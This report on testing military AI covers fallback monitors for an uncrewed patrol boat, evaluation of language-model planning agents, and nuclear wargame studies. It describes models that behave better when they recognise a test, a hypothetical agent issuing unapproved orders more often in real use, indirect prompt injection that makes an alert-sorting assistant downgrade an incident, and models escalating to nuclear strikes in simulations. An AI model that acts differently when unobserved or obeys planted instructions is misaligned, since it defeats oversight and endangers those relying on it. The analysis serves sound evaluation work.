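The last step is easy to forget, because by then the emergency seems to be over.

The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends testing with invalid inputs, slow networks, exhausted memory and events in an unexpected order, and suggests automating these tests. For the patrol boat, testers should include faults in the fallback itself. If they crash the monitor, something else has to detect that it has stopped. They should also inject faults in pairs, such as a frozen picture during jamming, since an opponent who attacks one link will probably attack others.

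Injected faults can be simpler than real ones. A tester who cuts the video stops the picture completely, while a failing radio may still deliver a new frame every 1.9 seconds. A monitor that tolerates gaps of that length would pass the test but never act at sea, leaving the operator to steer by a series of still images. The guidebook acknowledges that injected faults may not capture real conditions, so testers should copy faults from recorded failures where they can.

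It also helps if testers can adjust the trigger, which the XQ-58A's team could not easily do. Testers of the patrol boat could set the monitor to act at 600 metres instead of 320 and check the whole sequence with plenty of room. They would still need some trials at 320 metres, where the timing is tightest, with a remote-controlled target boat.

### Measuring detection, recovery and false alarms

Fallback tests need far fewer runs than tests of the overall failure rate, because testers cause the failures instead of waiting for them. If a monitor detects all 29 injected failures, testers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of similar failures. If it detects 90 out of 100, the true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%.

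The simulated runs put the patrol boat's rate of unsafe approaches at 5 in 100,000 encounters. Suppose its monitor detects 90% of these as they develop, and the fallback prevents 95% of the ones it detects. Together they prevent 85.5%, so the remaining rate is

5 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = about 0.7 in 100,000

Perfect detection would reduce this to 0.25, but a perfect recovery manoeuvre would reduce it only to 0.5, so engineers should work on the monitor first. A detection counts only if it comes in time, so testers should record whether the alarm went off and how many metres or seconds were left when it did.

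The easiest way to improve detection is to make the monitor more sensitive, which causes more false alarms. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an evaluation of a NASA-designed system for light aircraft, measures protection and nuisance separately for this reason. If the patrol boat's monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of encounters, the operator gets one needless hand-over a day. A real unsafe approach develops only about once in 200 days, so the operator would receive about 200 false alarms for each real one, and might well have stopped hurrying to the console before the real one came.

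Needless hand-overs can also cause accidents. In 100,000 encounters, the fallback prevents about 4.3 unsafe approaches but causes 1,000 needless hand-overs. If more than 1 in 230 of those hand-overs led to an unsafe approach, perhaps because the operator misread the scene and turned the wrong way, the boat would be safer without the fallback.

The operator's readiness needs its own measurements. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators and measures of the system's response time. The average time operators need is a poor guide to when a system should hand over control. The boat hands over control 500 metres from a ferry to give the operator 20 seconds, but if operators need 20 seconds on average, about half of the hand-overs come too late. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, operators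 must get 28 seconds for 95% of hand-overs to succeed, so the boat would have to hand over at about 580 metres.

Those times should come from operators who don't know a test is coming, including some near the end of a long watch. Operators' skills can also fade. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a US aviation safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes. If engineers eliminated the patrol boat's false alarms, its operator might go more than six months without taking the controls, and regular drills would have to replace the practice that false alarms had provided.

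### When one cause disables both the system and its fallback

The calculation of 0.7 in 100,000 assumes that the monitor works equally well in all conditions. In December 2020 an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud over Michigan and dived into a forest. The jet had a function that warns the pilot when the height remaining is no more than a 4 g pull-up would need, plus a buffer. But it took the height from a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, and in such a steep dive the altimeter was outside its working range. The Air Force's investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no ground warning from it. The dive that made the warning necessary had also disabled it. (This F-16 did not have a ground-collision avoidance system.)

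A failed part can have the same effect. In December 2023 another F-16 crashed in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments at the same time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Auto GCAS also needs satellite and inertial data, so a similar failure could both disorient a pilot and disable the system meant to help.

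For the patrol boat, the obvious shared cause is fog. If fog blinds the monitor as well as the classifier and detection falls to 40%, the remaining rate is

5 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.95) = 3.1 in 100,000

This is more than four times the earlier figure, and more realistic. Every unsafe approach in the simulated runs happened in fog with dense traffic, so the monitor's performance in clear weather has no effect on those failures. A tester who injected faults in the natural mix of weather would hardly notice the problem, because fog with dense traffic makes up only 1 in 1,000 encounters and the average detection rate would still be 89.95%.

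One remedy is to give the monitor different sensors from the AI. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes several diverse monitors. It demonstrates this with a neural network trained only on afternoon data. When the network runs at another time of day, a monitor slows or stops the vehicle if it is about to stray too far from its course. The monitors need sensors that fail in different conditions, because two cameras from different manufacturers would both be useless in fog.

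Another remedy is to trigger the fallback whenever the boat meets fog with dense traffic, without waiting for signs of an unsafe approach. This happens about once every ten days, so it would add far fewer interruptions than the daily false alarm. If the boat recognised the conditions 95% of the time and the fallback still worked in 95% of those cases, the remaining rate would be about 0.5 in 100,000.

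Handing over to the operator would be a bad fallback for a boat in fog, because the operator would see the same fog through its camera. The boat should probably slow down, sound its fog signal and keep clear of the shipping lane. Testers would have to measure the 95% for that manoeuvre in fog, since success in clear weather is weak evidence that it would work in fog.

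## Testing language models and AI agents for command and planning

The patrol boat's AI labels the vessels it meets and steers around them. The staff who decide where to send the boat may use a much less predictable kind of AI, the large language model, which generates text. Armed forces have begun using these models to summarise reports and suggest plans. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as databases and messaging systems, and works through a task in many steps with little supervision. It can choose which sources to consult, keep notes from one day to the next, and hand parts of the work to other agents.

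### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Pentagon launched its Agent Network in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The network builds partly on Palantir's technology for the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 Iran war, according to Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer. In Maven, a user can pick a target the AI has detected, compare available weapons and order the strike from the same screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains.

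The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. Testing is still necessary because a commander can't choose an option that the agents left out, and may not have time to check the sources behind the options they offer.

The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but describes no tests. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, so Agent Network's testers will probably have to develop some procedures themselves.

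### What established tests assume

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how far existing testing procedures apply to AI agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice depends on. They found eight assumptions and concluded that all of them hold less well for agents.

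One of their scenarios involves a planning system. A commander gives it an objective, and it develops possible plans over a long planning cycle. It keeps its earlier work in memory and revises its plans without waiting for instructions when the enemy moves or the weather changes. A lead agent, the orchestrator, delegates to three others. One plans supplies, one plans strikes, and one plans where to collect information. The orchestrator then combines their work.

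In an invented example, a force that includes ten patrol boats must keep a strait open for two weeks. The supply agent's plan keeps four boats in port each day for fuel and repairs, and the collection agent's plan sends eight to sea. Each plan is reasonable, and a tester who checked the agents separately would pass both, but together they need 12 boats. Human staffs tend to find such conflicts when they compare drafts. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when an orchestrator takes over the coordination.

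The system's memory can also change how it behaves after it has passed its tests. On day 5, it might infer from two reports that enemy boats stay in harbour at night, and save that as a note. By day 9, it may be treating the note as a fact. Because nobody has updated the software, no rule requires a retest.

The AI might also start to prioritise destroying coastal missile launchers over protecting shipping. That could be a sensible response to new intelligence or a misreading of what the commander wanted, and the plan would look the same either way.

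| Group | What established tests assume | How the planning system weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It composes plans that nobody listed |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources |
| | The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after testing |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step builds on the last, so small differences grow |
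| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes it without an update |
| | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Plans that are valid separately can conflict |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can stop it in time | It may produce options faster than staff can check them |

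Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents and from published test methods, without testing an agent. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The findings are good evidence of a gap in the public methods, but they are of little use for judging how well any particular system works.

All three methods in this report have to change to test AI agents. A simulation has to include the databases, messages and colleagues that an agent might consult. Stress-testing has to cover what the agent reads as well as the physical conditions around it, and failure scenarios have to show how an error passes from one agent to the next.

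The US military already has simulated networks that could serve as test sites. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an AI network sensor in a National Guard cyber exercise with about 1,500 virtual machines and more than 300 participants. Unplanned network faults interrupted the sensor's data, which might never have happened in a more controlled laboratory test. Although the sensor was not a language model, an agent that queries many systems would face the same kind of interruption.

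### Simulated crises in 2024 and 2025

Most published experiments test the language model by itself, usually by asking it to play a national leader or adviser in a crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each of which played all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, with escalation scores ranging from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

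Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison with people is valuable because an escalation score alone can't show whether a model is more aggressive than the staff it would advise.

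Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's experiment with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words that told the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of the model's word choice almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can halve the score, other words might double it, so a test result applies only to a model with the prompt and settings used in the test. The scoring also ignored whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

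### Newer models in nuclear crises

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Researchers still test models in simulated nuclear crises because models could influence the advice that leaders receive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

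Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that the models' training may be responsible. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that a model that never conceded may have been playing to win under the game's rules. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner.

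Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. An evaluator who had stopped the game after 18 turns would have judged the model cautious. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario's story.

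In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) reduced the crisis to a single decision. The model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear strike won the game immediately. The prompt included the leaders' expectation that they would win but did not mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and none of 30 in Japanese.

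The language the model reasoned in affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The seemingly harmless instruction to write out its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered 9,514 versions of them five times each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different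 nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned the option of a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points for any model.

### What a wargame result can show

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
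| Touchent | One move in a game where launching wins at no cost | 93–100% of runs, depending on the language and situation |
| Payne | Up to 40 turns in a game that gives territory to the side that escalates further | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options, with no winner | Under 2% of responses |

Payne's figure covers whole games, so it would be higher than a figure for single decisions anyway. But Touchent's and Jensen's figures both cover single decisions, and one is more than 45 times the other. None of the three is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear war. The model seems to respond strongly to what the game rewards.

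A wargame can show that a model is capable of recommending something terrible, and can identify changes in wording or role that make this more likely. It can also compare models under identical conditions, but their ranking may not hold for a different task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful of the eight models Jensen tested in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

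A wargame cannot show how often a model would fail in service unless the prompt, documents, tools and users are close to the real ones. Choosing from a fixed list of options is also unlike staff work. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 on other subjects, often to combine options or attach conditions.

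For a tool like Agent Network, the effect on commanders matters most. Evaluators could give several staffs the same simulated crisis, some with the tool and some without it, and compare their decisions. This would cost far more than collecting 380,000 automated answers, but it would show whether officers notice and reject bad advice.

### Repeated trials

Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of their escalation questions. In 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options changed at random between runs, which may explain some of the variation, but the order should not affect advice about nuclear weapons.

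A single run can be misleading. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, there is still a 33% chance that none of five runs will include one.

A model that responds consistently is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of responses.

To repeat a trial with an agent, testers have to restore its memory, tools and data to the same starting point. Otherwise they can't tell random variation from the effect of what it learned in the previous trial. They also need to know how large the random variation is before they can claim an improvement. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

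### When a model recognises a test

More test runs won't show how a model behaves in real use if it behaves differently in tests. AI developers and outside researchers have found that language models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Some models have written in their reasoning that a task looks artificial, and some of these have behaved better afterwards.

In Touchent's experiment, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This shows how much a model's response can depend on whether it treats a situation as real. It doesn't show that the models could have worked out for themselves that they were in a game, because Touchent told them.

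Suppose the planning system sends an order without approval in 1 of every 1,000 tasks it takes to be tests, and in 20 of every 1,000 it takes to be real. If it recognises 90% of simulated tasks as tests, the simulation will show about 3 unapproved orders per 1,000 tasks. In service, where it takes every task to be real, there will be 20 per 1,000.

A model that takes a crisis for a board game may launch missiles that it would never recommend to a real commander, so Payne's and Touchent's results could instead overstate the danger. Evaluators often can't tell whether results overstate or understate it.

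Evaluators can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same task with more and less realistic details. If invented country names and round numbers change the agent's behaviour, the simulated results are a poor guide to how it will behave in service. A better check is to run the agent alongside a real staff, on real message traffic, without letting anyone act on its output. A model may recognise a test without saying so, so evaluators shouldn't be reassured if it never mentions being tested.

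### Judging the whole course of action

A planning agent might send a draft order to a boat by mistake, cancel it, and then produce an excellent plan. A tester who graded only the plan would miss the mistake. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend judging the agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of sources it consulted, tools it used and tasks it delegated.

Testers need a log of every step the agent takes, including which saved notes it used. They can then check some rules automatically. For example, a program can check whether any order went to a unit before an officer approved it, regardless of how the agent worded its messages or which plan it chose.

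Deciding whether an agent ignored an important report takes judgement, and expert reviewers can't read thousands of logs, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues list several weaknesses of this approach. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with human experts, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning can change a judge's verdict. In one experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Model judges are useful for choosing which logs people should read, but a pass from one is not enough to certify an agent.

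### Injected faults in tools, data and messages

Fault injection works for agents much as it does for the patrol boat's fallback, but an error can spread further. Suppose testers record a normal run of the planning system, change one fuel report from 4 tonnes to 40, then replay the run and track the false figure. The supply agent may flag the figure, or include it in a confidently worded summary that gives the orchestrator no sign of the error.

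Because the plans vary even without the false report, testers have to compare many runs. If 4 of 50 normal runs produce a plan that needs more fuel than the force has, and 22 of 50 runs with the false report do, the report has clearly caused most of the difference. Testers can inject the same error at other points, such as the orchestrator's instructions or an agent's saved notes, to find out where a check would help most. They can also run the system without saved notes to see how much the memory matters.

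An opponent can inject faults too, without breaking into the network. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts cybersecurity alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant follows them and downgrades a serious incident. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. An opponent has many chances to try it against an agent that reads captured documents or foreign websites.

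Testers should attack the assembled system as well as each model in it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together and got unsafe results 43% of the time. Neither model had complied more than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim such as "the planning system is reliable". They propose ten narrower ones, which testers might be able to support as the methods mature:

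- For specifiability, the system has a defined role and context, testers can recognise an unsafe course of action even if the final answer looks acceptable, and the system checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before carrying them out.
- For stability, testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from random variation, trace its cause, and correct it everywhere it has spread.
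- For composability, testers have measured how the assembled system differs from its parts, can observe the messages between agents, can trace a failure to its origin, and can detect new behaviour that appears only in the assembly.

The rule that an officer must approve every order is probably the easiest to support. A separate program can block any unapproved order, whatever the language model does, much as the patrol boat's monitor can overrule its steering. Engineers can test that program thoroughly. They can't build and test a similar check for the objective "keep the strait open", because nobody can turn it into a complete set of rules.

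Some evidence can be collected only once a system is in service. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed testing and regularly giving it some of the same tasks as the version in use. If the two versions' plans differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the original test results may no longer apply. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a retest.

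None of the ten claims covers supervisability, which Richard and colleagues left out because it needs experiments with human operators. That is a serious omission for Agent Network, whose main safeguard is the commander's decision. Approval records would not be enough to assess supervision, because officers might approve 99% of the system's options either because the options are very good or because they have stopped reading them. Testers could find out by planting 20 flawed plans among the real ones during an exercise and counting how many the officers reject.

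## What simulated tests cannot show about combat

Officers in an exercise know that nobody will die if they approve a flawed plan. Evaluators can remove some differences between tests and combat by improving the simulator. If the patrol boat's simulated rudder turns too fast, engineers can time the real one and correct the model. But nobody can measure how an opponent will respond to a boat it has never seen, or how an operator will behave when first under fire, so adding detail to the simulator would only add guesses about them.

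Four things are especially hard to simulate: opponents who adapt, wartime conditions nobody has recorded, people under the pressure of combat, and systems that have never operated together.

### Accuracy outside test conditions

Some of the best-known field failures do not belong to any of these four, and better data could have reduced them. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to a general quoted by Air Force Times. The general said it had been trained on the wrong data. This is a single remark about an old experimental tool, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is too large to put down to bad luck.

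According to Pentagon data published in 2024, the Maven Smart System identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are for an older version of the software. Air Force Times gives no figure for analysts looking at the same poor images, so some of the drop may come from images that nobody could read. Engineers can address this problem with more images of snow and haze, real or simulated.

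### Opponents who adapt

A real opponent watches a system in action and changes its methods, but a simulated one is limited to what its programmers gave it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later because Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur is not an AI system, and these are one analyst's figures. But even a perfectly accurate test against the first week's jamming could have been useless for predicting the shell's performance by the sixth week.

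Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate has no test data behind it, but manufacturers seldom understate their products' performance. The company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

An opponent can also study the AI itself. The National Academies describe attacks in which an opponent gives a model many inputs and uses its responses to work out what its training data contained and where it is weak. An opponent could, for example, send out fishing boats in different disguises and note which ones the patrol boat follows. The Academies expect attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s.

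Testers can't predict which countermeasure will come next, but they can measure how quickly the programme recovers from one. In an invented example, the patrol boat detects 90% of disguised attack boats for six weeks, until the opponent finds a new disguise that cuts detection to 30%. The developers then need ten weeks to collect pictures, retrain the classifier, test it and install it. If this cycle repeats, detection averages 52.5% over time. If the developers needed only two weeks, the average would be 75%. With the ten-week response, raising each new version's detection rate from 90% to 95% would add only about two percentage points to the average.

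A simulation is well suited to rehearsing this. One team invents a disguise, another has to notice the fall in detection and fix it, and the evaluator times the response. The evaluator can also check how badly the boat fails before the fix, since a boat that refers more vessels to its operator when it can't identify them is much safer than one that lets them all pass. The rehearsal won't show how long a real opponent will take to find a disguise, which could be six days rather than six weeks.

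### Wartime conditions with no reference data

Evaluators validate a simulator by comparing it with real data, but they have none for some wartime conditions. Armed forces keep certain radar and jamming modes secret until a war starts, so nobody on the other side has recorded them. The patrol boat's evaluators have years of shipping records for the strait, but none that show it with burning tankers, drifting mines and fishing crews who have switched off their transponders for fear of being seen.

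*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon avoid redundant work by giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. These might include shared models of the threat. But if a shared model is wrong, every programme that uses it will make the same mistake, and their matching results will look like confirmation that the model is right.

When a number is unknown, the evaluator can still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. Fog with dense traffic already accounts for 0.5 unsafe approaches in 10,000 encounters, half of the boat's limit. In the earlier ranking, jammed satellite navigation had a 10% chance of failure, with a plausible range of 5% to 30%. If each of those failures is an unsafe approach and nothing else goes wrong, the boat reaches its limit when jamming affects only 5 encounters in 10,000. Across the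 full range of failure rates, that threshold lies between about 2 and 10 encounters in 10,000.

This result is useful even if the wartime rate of jamming is unknown. An opponent that jams at all will probably do so in more than 10 of every 10,000 encounters, so before the boat goes to war it needs another way to fix its position. But the 5% to 30% range is itself a judgement about jammers that may be better than the ones the testers own.

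### People under combat pressure

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so the system would have passed a test that did not include the crew.

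The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made roughly the opposite mistake, by trusting what the screen showed. Pressure can therefore make people trust a machine more or less, so an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that stress makes everyone, say, 20% more trusting.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates from language models risk making operators too deferential. That is plausible, and research on other automated systems supports it, but their article reports no experiment with targeting staff.

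Simulators with real operators can measure part of the effect. In the exercise with 20 flawed plans hidden among the real ones, an evaluator could give officers ten minutes for each plan, then one minute for each plan in a new set. If they reject 18 flawed plans with ten minutes and 9 with one, time pressure clearly matters, and the evaluator can test whether a different screen layout helps officers reject more of them. Lack of sleep, noise and broken radios are easy to add to a simulation, but fear, grief and responsibility for real deaths are hard to reproduce.

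People may do better or worse in combat than in an exercise, so the exercise result can't be treated as a best case. Some officers will be more careful when the missiles are real, and others will approve everything because their own side is under attack.

These experiments also take time to arrange. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. It is hardly possible to train, test and compare several staffs in a month, so the experiment may use an older model than the one used in the war.

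### Systems that have never operated together

A force with 30 kinds of software-controlled system has 435 pairs of them that might interfere with each other. If developers update each system every three months, there are 120 updates a year, and each mix of versions lasts about three days. A large exercise takes months to plan, so by the time it starts, the force will be running different software from the versions the planners meant to test.

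Two accidents in US Navy tests of uncrewed boats, reported by Reuters in August 2025, show how hard it can be to make separate systems work together. In July 2025, one boat stalled off California, and another from a different manufacturer hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain, who survived, into the sea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

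Video shows that the collision happened, but the explanation comes from an unnamed source. Nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many runs took place without an accident. Both accidents also happened in peacetime tests, which is where accidents like these should happen.

A simulation might well have revealed the problem behind the first accident. Engineers could run both manufacturers' software on linked computers, stall one boat in the path of the other, and see how the other responds. This test is cheap enough to repeat after every update, and it is very good at finding mismatched message formats and late signals. The second accident would have been harder to find, because the simulator would have had to model a tow line, a crewed boat and a person making a mistake.

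Some of the most important interactions in war are between systems that testers can't connect. An ally may refuse to share its software, and an opponent certainly will. If a patrol boat turns away from an uncrewed enemy boat that is programmed to follow, and each reacts within a fraction of a second, the two could end up in a shipping lane before either operator notices. Simulating opponents with different reaction rules can show whether this is possible, but not whether the enemy's boat actually uses one of those rules.

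### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor's article. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had hit the school and that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

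The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016.

Most reporting agrees that the intelligence was out of date, though the details come largely from unnamed officials. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*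 (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

Maven was certainly in use. In a talk quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief explained that it combined information about enemy positions, identified the units best placed to strike them and generated courses of action. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. None of this establishes what part, if any, the AI played in choosing the school.

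The accounts differ on that question. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials who blame the people who compile target lists. They say the base was probably on a list built over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review named reliance on Palantir's AI as a contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline goes well beyond that finding. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

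These accounts may be compatible. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, and others could then have trusted it more readily because it came through a modern system that had got most things right.

It is also unclear how carefully anyone reviewed this target. Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A further, optional process called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear from The Decoder's summary whether Central Command started the process.

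No official finding has been made public. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report to the command in April, according to lawmakers cited by Cohen. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

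If the reported failures are accurate, a simulation of the targeting software alone would have missed most of them, whatever the AI did or didn't do:

| Reported failure | Result of testing only the software | Test more likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military building | Pass, because the software handles the entry as designed | Compare a sample of entries with recent images and public sources |
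| The analyst's note was in an unconnected tool | Pass, unless testers include that tool | Enter a correction in each real tool and see whether it reaches the target list |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Pass, because the warnings appear | Plant out-of-date targets in a staff exercise and count how many officers send back |

The first row is the most troubling for an evaluator, because if testers take the right answers from the same database, they will count a strike on the school as a success.

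Software tests could still have helped. A tester could have found out in an afternoon whether the platform let users continue after a warning, and the programme could then have decided whether it should. If a language model summarised target files, testers could have checked whether its summaries kept the date of the last image. But people under pressure choose whether to bypass a warning in the first hours of a war, and a staff exercise would have shown only how they behave in a simulated one.

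The number of targets matters even if the software adds no errors. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 target entries is dangerously out of date and that reviewers catch 80% of those. A list of 1,000 targets contains five such entries, and reviewers miss one. A list of 13,000 contains 65, and they miss 13. If the faster pace also cuts the share they catch to 40%, they miss 39. A test that measured only the software's accuracy on each target would give the same score in all three cases.

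### Mixed exercises and free-playing opponents

The usual response to these problems is to make tests more like war. In a mixed exercise, a few real patrol boats might go to sea with tired crews and real radio trouble, while computers simulate the other hundred vessels and the missiles. The crews have to cope with salt, swell and their crewmates, which no simulator reproduces well, and testers get a far larger battle than they could afford to stage with real vessels.

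When a test combines real boats with a simulated battle, the enemy in the simulated part is still invented. In the live part, testers can't freely jam satellite navigation near civilian ships and airliners, and safety rules keep the boats further apart than a hostile crew would. An opponent can also watch the live part by satellite, so testers must either leave their best tactics untested or risk helping the opponent prepare for them.

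Another remedy is to let the people who play the enemy do as they like. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large US exercise that mixed live and simulated forces, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats. By most accounts the attack sank 16 simulated ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and later restricted what the opposing side could do.

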